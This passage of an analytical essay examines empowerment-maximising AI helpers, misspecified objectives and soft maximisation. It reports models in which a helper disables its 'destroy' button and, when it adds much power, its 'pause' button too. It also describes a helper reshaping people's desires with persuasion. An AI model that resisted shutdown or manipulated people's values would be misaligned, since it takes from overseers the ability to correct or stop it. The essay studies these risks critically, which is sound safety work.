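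The last method is to change the person. Cannell responded to the case of the helper that spends Monday making someone hungrier for power by saying that creating wealth directly would work better. But the helper can do both, and a maximiser will if direct help adds 20 bits and persuasion adds another 2 with little effort. In the essay, Cannell describes influencing people with "clever words" as "fairly low hanging fruit", and expects an AI eventually to change parts of people's minds if those minds limit their power.

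The essay's defence is that such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest, because of convergence. This is circular when the helper changes what someone wants. Once a helper has persuaded a person to care only about power, the convergence argument holds trivially for them, whatever they cared about before.

Effective empowerment gives the helper a different bad incentive. The person who always chose mint tea from four drinks scored 0 bits, and a helper could raise that to 2 by persuading them to choose at random. Heitzig and Potham's measure is safer in this respect because it counts every possible goal equally, whichever one the person has.

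### When an objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the general danger mathematically. A person values several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so having less of one attribute makes room for more of another. They prove that if the machine's optimisation settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could give up a little more of that attribute to gain more of one that the objective includes.

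Their main theorem gives the conditions under which this becomes a disaster. For every level of utility, the set of states that the budget allows and that give the person at least that much utility must be compact, which roughly means that it is impossible to move forever in any direction without leaving the set. Utility then eventually falls below any given level, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough.

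Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Utility is $x + y$, the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and neither attribute can fall below zero. A machine told to maximise happiness alone ends at about $x = 4.25$ and $y = 0$. If both attributes start at 3, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If both start at 2, utility rises slightly from 4. But if beauty could fall to −100, utility would end near −96.

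Neth objects that the theorem predicts unlimited harm only when the missing attributes can fall far enough, and that its compactness condition excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. Neth points out that optimising a proxy can still do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

The theorem doesn't transfer directly to empowerment. Its proof requires an objective that always increases with the attributes it mentions, but capacity stops increasing at the ceiling that the recorder reaches. The proof also requires that cutting back on anything missing from the objective frees resources for the rest. Cutting back on food or sleep doesn't do this, because a starving or exhausted person can do very little, so a helper that maximised options would protect both without being told to.

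Other things people value do compete with options, such as an expensive meal eaten alone or a free afternoon that they could have spent learning a trade. Pain that doesn't limit what someone can do is also missing from the score, so a helper would spend less on treating it if the money could buy more options. The mechanism in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first proof applies to all of these, even if the harm has a limit.

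We can therefore read the convergence argument as a claim that most things people value are more like food than like the free afternoon. Cannell concedes that full optimisation might eventually "strip away some of our human values", though not the majority. Another commenter replied that the values furthest from empowerment are the ones that determine what kind of future the power produces. That seems logically right to me, since two people with equal power can want opposite futures.

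 They could share every step towards gaining power and differ only in how they used it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can get better outcomes by revising the machine's objective as it works. This works only if the machine lets people interrupt it.

### Maximising softly

Heitzig and Potham try to limit the damage by having their helper maximise only softly. It usually picks actions with high scores but sometimes picks others, with probability

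$$\pi_r(a) \propto 2^{\beta_r Q(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the long-term power, in bits, that the helper expects from action $a$. The parameter $\beta_r$ sets how hard it maximises. If $\beta_r$ is too low, the helper often takes actions that it correctly expects to disempower people. If it is too high, the helper seeks out actions that only seem empowering, either because its model is wrong or because the measure misses some aspect of power. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several other proposals for limiting how hard a machine pursues an objective that may be wrong.

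Suppose a helper has 1,000 sound actions with equal scores, and one harmful action that its model overrates by 15 bits. With $\beta_r = 1$, it takes the harmful action 97 per cent of the time. This falls to 15 per cent with $\beta_r = 0.5$ and 0.3 per cent with $\beta_r = 0.1$. But at $\beta_r = 0.1$, the helper chooses an action that really is 5 bits better than another only 1.4 times as often, so it isn't much use. It also still has about an even chance of taking the harmful action at least once in 250 decisions.

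A $\beta_r$ setting that is safe for a weak helper may be unsafe for a strong one, because a helper that searches more widely will probably find actions with larger errors in their scores. Doubling an action's error has the same effect on the odds that the helper chooses it as doubling $\beta_r$.

### A pause button and a destroy button

Heitzig and Potham also worked out whether their helper would let someone switch it off. In their model, a person has $y$ bits of power while the helper is active and only $x$ bits without it. The helper can enable or disable two buttons, "pause" and "destroy". A working button gives the person another choice, which adds 1 bit. The helper expects the person to press "pause" with probability $p$ at each step and "destroy" with probability $q$.

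They conclude that for most parameter values the helper will disable the destroy button but leave the pause button working, because a pause only interrupts its assistance, whereas destruction ends it permanently. The helper also disables the pause button if $p$, $q$ or $y - x$ is too large. The calculation assumes that the helper fully maximises, so a softly maximising helper would sometimes act differently.

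The proof contains a slip that makes the helper look more tolerant than it is. For one person with $I$ bits of power, the paper's objective gives a reward of $-2^{-\xi\eta I}$ at each moment, where $\eta$ is the aversion to uneven power over time. The proof uses $-I^{-\xi\eta}$ instead. Let $d = y - x$ be the power that the helper adds. When $x$ and $y$ are large, the proof's version has the helper allow pausing if $\gamma_r\, p\, d < 1$. With $\xi = \eta = 1$, the objective as defined gives

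$$\gamma_r\, p\, (2^d - 1) < 1.$$

The table shows how often the person could press each button before the helper disabled it, with $\gamma_r = 0.99$. The last column assumes the person never presses "pause".

| Power the helper adds | Pause limit, as in the proof | Pause limit, corrected | Destroy limit, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | none | none | 0.17% |
| 3 bits | 34% | 14% | 0.03% |
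| 5 bits | 20% | 3.3% | 0.008% |
| 10 bits | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0002% |

A helper that adds 1 bit always allows pausing. Adding 10 bits multiplies the person's options by about a thousand, and a helper that does this disables the pause button if it expects a pause more than once in 1,000 steps. So in this model, a helper that is more useful to people is less likely to let them stop it.

The calculation also leaves out the best reason for pressing either button, which is that the helper's measure may be wrong. Cannell argues that the ability to correct an AI is useful only if the AI starts with the wrong objective, and might not be needed if empowerment is sufficient. But people can't easily tell from an AI's behaviour whether its objective is right. Cannell expects even an AI that aims to empower people to gather power for itself first, so it would initially look much like a selfish one. Cannell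 proposes inspecting the AI's internal workings and testing it in simulated worlds before release.

Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in their whole approach, and suggest two changes to the helper's model. The helper could assume that it might break down at any time, which should discourage it from making people depend on it. It could also assume a small chance that it will become corrupted and work to reduce people's power. This second assumption might give the helper a reason to keep the destroy button working, but it would protect people only from faults that develop later, not from a measure of power that was wrong from the start.
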